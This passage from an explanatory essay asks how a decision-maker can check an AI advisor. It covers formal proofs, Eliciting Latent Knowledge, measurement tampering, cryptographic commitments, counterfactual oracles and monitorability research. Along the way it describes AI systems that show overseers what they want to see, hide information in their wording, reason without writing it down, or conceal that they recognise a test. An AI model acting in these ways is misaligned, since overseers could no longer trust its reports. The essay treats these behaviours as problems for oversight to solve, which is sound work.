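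That mistake would soon become obvious, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but easier than the advertised theorem is more dangerous. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could have been misled.

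Small details of a statement can matter a lot. The usual example of a hard-to-calculate quantity is the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which differs from the easily calculated *determinant* only in some plus and minus signs. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. A proof that covers every number system needs a different example for those systems, as 凤凰网 explains.

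An audit of another of Claude's proofs shows how to check a statement. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released Claude's solution to the *invariant subspace problem*. It concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear operation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller "closed" part of the space, other than the part containing only zero, into itself. Claude constructed an operation that maps no such part into itself.

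Mathematicians had found such operations in the 1980s for *Banach spaces*, a broader class, so the easiest way to fake the result would have been to prove it for those spaces instead. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced the Lean definitions and confirmed that they describe Hilbert spaces. The auditors also made the statement false by deleting the word "closed", and Lean rejected the proof.

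They then ran the proof through three separately written checkers. This guards against errors in the kernel, and Lean has had at least one error that could have let a false proof through. An AI system far better than people at mathematics might well be the first to find another, but it could exploit that error only if all three checkers shared it.

The proof also settled a disagreement in which a minister judging by reputation would have chosen the wrong side. In 2023, two mathematicians had published arguments that every such operation on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace. One of them was Per Enflo, who had found one of the famous Banach-space examples.

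Statements aren't always short enough to check easily. In a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a library of formal proofs written by AI, carries a warning that people still need to check that its statements match the original papers.

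Most policy questions are too vague for a formal or interactive proof. Even when the claim is exact, such as that a bridge design can carry a given load, whoever writes the definitions decides which loads count. If the advisor writes the definitions, the minister's staff should spend their time checking those instead of the proof.

### A diamond behind a camera

Most facts about a project are physical, and the minister learns them through instruments and inspections. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes how every instrument could show what people want to see while the facts are quite different.

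In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating the locks, doors and other machinery, while people watch through a camera. Its *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast video looks good to people. But a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera looks just as good as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

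The predictor may well represent the theft in its internal activity, since forecasting the video requires information about the picture. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider training a *reporter*, which reads that activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they were sure of the answer. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's activity represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe.

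| What happened | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Thief took it openly | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| Thief took it and left a picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters disagree only in the last case, which people can't label correctly. If such a case gets into the training data by accident, people will label it "yes", and training will favor the human simulator. More cameras would expose some of these tricks, but not any that worked on every camera.

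A human simulator would be like an advisor that could predict the minister's private signal perfectly. It would agree with her whenever she could check the answer, so she could learn nothing from that agreement about the cases she couldn't check.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for ways that several remedies could fail. AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor knows and so label harder cases, but this fails if training has given the predictor knowledge that people couldn't reach even with help. Another remedy is to penalize complicated reporters, in the hope that simulating a person is more complicated than translating. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translating may be more complicated. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. They also consider rewarding reporters whose answers are useful to a second AI system,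 because the truth is more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. A reporter that simulates a person could get around this by hiding the useful information from people in the wording of its answers.

These objections show that the remedies could fail, but not that they usually would. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a remedy if they can describe one plausible way it fails. Someone who only needed a method that usually works might keep several of these remedies. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. It rewarded 32 of them, but none solved the problem in the worst case.

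Later researchers tested simpler methods on real models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. They gave a model many claims x along with their negations, and searched its internal activity for a pattern that assigned each a probability p while keeping this total small:

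(p(x) + p(not x) − 1)² + min(p(x), p(not x))².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the method from giving both a probability of one half. The method never uses the right answers, yet it was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that many patterns besides truth also fit this description. When they added the opinion of a character named Alice to each text, the method could pick out what Alice thought instead of what was true. This is much like confusing the direct translator with the human simulator.

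Methods that start from some known answers have done better. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They trained a simple statistical tool on the models' internal activity in cases without "Bob". When "Bob" appeared, the tool recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful answers on a standard measure of accuracy. On questions harder than those in its training, it recovered 75%. The minister's advisor may be a harder case, since these models had learned only one crude kind of error and did not hide anything.

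Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested the vault problem more directly in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which several measurements could all look good, either because the outcome was good or because something had tampered with them. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but missed some tampering.

### Instruments and witnesses the advisor can't reach

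Until such methods are reliable, the minister can try to use instruments that the advisor can neither alter nor recognize. Volkswagen's diesel cars show why recognition matters. For years they passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected test conditions from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned on the full pollution controls only then. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software didn't recognize road driving as a test, so the portable equipment could detect the excess without being more accurate than the laboratory's.

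Several instruments protect the minister better than one only if faking their readings takes several separate acts. Suppose she sends soil from a site to three laboratories, and the advisor or its owner has a 20% chance of corrupting each one. If those chances are independent, all three results will be false less than 1% of the time. But if one drilling crew collected all the soil, and someone has a 20% chance of corrupting the crew, the chance of three false results that agree is at least 20%. She could reduce this risk by having her own staff collect some samples and adding unlabeled ones whose strength she already knows.

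Readings also have to reach the minister unaltered. In the case of the Chinese ship, the error came from the chatbot that interpreted the intelligence. If an AI system summarizes a laboratory result for her, that result is no longer independent of the system, however carefully the laboratory worked.

A human witness can notice things that nobody thought to measure, such as water in a trench that the plans show as dry. The advisor can't change what the witness saw, but it may change how he interprets it, so he should write down his observations before he hears the advisor's explanation. Even then, neither he nor the laboratories can settle whether the project is worth its cost.

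### Records that nobody can change afterwards

Writing something down early is useful only if others can be sure nobody changed it later. A *cryptographic commitment* provides this assurance. In the bets on the engineer's opinion, it would keep the opinion hidden until the advisor had spoken and still stop the minister from misreporting it.

The engineer can write down his opinion together with a long random string and put both through a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text. He publishes the code before the advisor speaks and reveals the text and the random string afterwards. Anyone can then recalculate the code and confirm that he hasn't changed the opinion he recorded. Without the random string, the advisor could discover his opinion early by calculating the code for each of the two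 possible opinions and seeing which one matched.

To cheat, the engineer would need to find two texts, one favorable and one not, with the same code. With the widely used function SHA-256, that would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts by trial and error. But better mathematics can reduce the number of attempts needed. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different documents with the same code under an older function, SHA-1.

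An advisor's developer could commit to a model in a similar way, by publishing a hash of the whole system. Auditors with access to the system could then confirm that the minister used the version outsiders had tested. This would make it harder to alter the advisor quietly between the tests and her question. It would not make the advisor more truthful, since a developer could also commit to the 3/7 rule.

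A commitment proves only that someone chose a text earlier, and the same person can commit to many texts. An advisor that knew nothing about ten projects could seal a list for each of the 1,024 ways to label them good or bad, wait for the results, and open only the list that turned out to be right. The minister therefore needs a register of everything the advisor has sealed.

*Timestamps* fix the date of a record. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking each new record to the hash of the one before it. If a service occasionally prints a code from this chain in a newspaper, anyone who wants to insert an earlier false record would have to change the printed copies too. If the minister's site survey has a reliable timestamp from 2015, she can be confident that no AI system made it up to support this year's recommendation, though she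 still can't be sure that the surveyors were right.

### When AI breaks the locks

All this depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard for anyone to solve, and AI systems are getting better at solving them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

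Anthropic and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. Each company had been testing models it hadn't released when its researchers came across flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are moving their own systems to newer methods by the first half of 2027.

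The US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, it and two other federal bodies jointly said that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true if the weaknesses are serious but few people can exploit them yet.

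The companies haven't named the affected methods, so outsiders can't be sure which records are still safe. Hash functions are probably unaffected, because the companies say the weaknesses don't extend to the new "post-quantum" standards from the US standards agency NIST, and those standards rely on hash functions. Digital signatures are more doubtful. Many use elliptic curves, and The Rupture Brief points out that the companies haven't said whether that mathematics is affected.

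A broken signature method would cast doubt on even old records, because a forger could sign a document today and put any date on it. The minister's staff could protect genuine records by timestamping them again with a method that still works, before forgeries become possible. A code printed in an old newspaper would stay useful as long as its hash function remained secure.

Outsiders could check the July attack on HAWK much more easily than the December findings. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and watch the attack recover secret keys within hours. The companies have good reason to withhold their methods for the December findings, but the public has to rely on their word and the government's.

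An advisor with great mathematical ability might break a commitment before anyone else knew it was possible. The minister can partly guard against this by choosing the right kind of commitment. No commitment is secure against both a reader and a writer with unlimited computing power, but some kinds hide the text from any reader, and others stop any writer from changing it. The engineer should seal his opinion with the kind that no reader can break, since the advisor is the reader. When the advisor seals a forecast, the minister should insist on the kind that no writer can break. A paper envelope in a lawyer's safe would serve either purpose without any mathematics, if the minister trusts the lawyer.

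### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

A sealed forecast can still influence events once someone opens it. If an advisor predicts that a bank will fail, depositors who hear the prediction may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accuracy could therefore gain by making self-fulfilling predictions.

Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* removes this incentive. He and Xavier O'Rorke describe it in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). After the AI system answers a question, a random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. People later find out what happened without the system's help, and an automatic process scores the erased answer. The system's reward is

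reward = score(answer, outcome) if nobody read the answer, and 0 otherwise.

The system is rewarded for accuracy only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it earns nothing by influencing people. A system that optimizes only for this reward and can't predict which answers will be erased does best by answering as if nobody will ever read it.

The design assumes that the system wants nothing but its score, which isn't true of the minister's advisor. It also gains G from each approval, and it gets approvals only when she reads its answers. Let e be the share of answers that she leaves unread, and let K be what the advisor loses in score when an unread recommendation turns out to be for a bad project. Lying about a bad project gains it nothing on average if

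K ≥ G(1 − e)/e.

If she leaves one answer in a hundred unread, K must be at least 99G, but if she leaves one in ten, 9G is enough.

Leaving answers unread has another drawback, because she has to learn how those projects would have turned out. If she followed her prior and rejected them all, she would never find out. Suppose she approves them all instead, 70% of them are bad, and the advisor is honest about the rest. She is then right about 99.3% of all projects if she leaves one answer in a hundred unread, and 93% if she leaves one in ten unread. She could avoid building bad projects by investigating the unread cases thoroughly and independently, but only if she could establish the truth without the advisor.

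The questions she can ask are also limited. The oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody heard its answer, so it can't directly tell her what will happen if she follows its advice. It works best for facts that won't change because she reads the answer, such as the strength of the soil or next year's rainfall. A forecast of how a rival government will behave may become wrong as soon as she acts on it.

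The advisor must not be able to predict which answers the decision-maker will leave unread. Even when she leaves an answer unread, answers from copies of the same system could affect the events that determine the advisor's score if other people read them.

### Looking inside the advisor

The minister might need less ground truth about the project if she had evidence about whether the advisor was being honest. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it works. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

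The institute's tests show that written reasoning is becoming less reliable for this purpose. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are getting better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the team had expected.

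Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, has the same concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The team now prioritizes tools that help with safety soon over explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

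*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns another's internal activity into a written description, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed researchers were testing it but didn't say so, and other methods supported these findings. That could help the minister, since an advisor that recognizes a test may behave better during it. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could help with reconstruction and still mislead its reader.

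Even an imperfect monitor could make a large difference. Suppose no rule binds the advisor, so it recommends all hundred projects, and the monitor flags 90% of its lies and 5% of its honest recommendations. If the minister approves only the unflagged projects, she approves 28.5 good ones and 7 bad ones on average, and is right 91.5% of the time. The monitor has to catch about 59% of the lies to be any use to her with that rate of false alarms.

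The minister also has to know how well the monitor works on this advisor. Developers can measure that most easily on models they have trained to lie, but a model that accidentally learned to favor approval may look different inside. If the minister believed that the monitor caught 90% of lies when it caught only half, she would be right just 63.5% of the time, less often than if she rejected every project. Training the advisor until the monitor stopped flagging lies could produce this situation, because it would reward undetected lies as well as honesty. The minister can't inspect the model herself, so she would need someone other than its developer to confirm that this hadn't happened.
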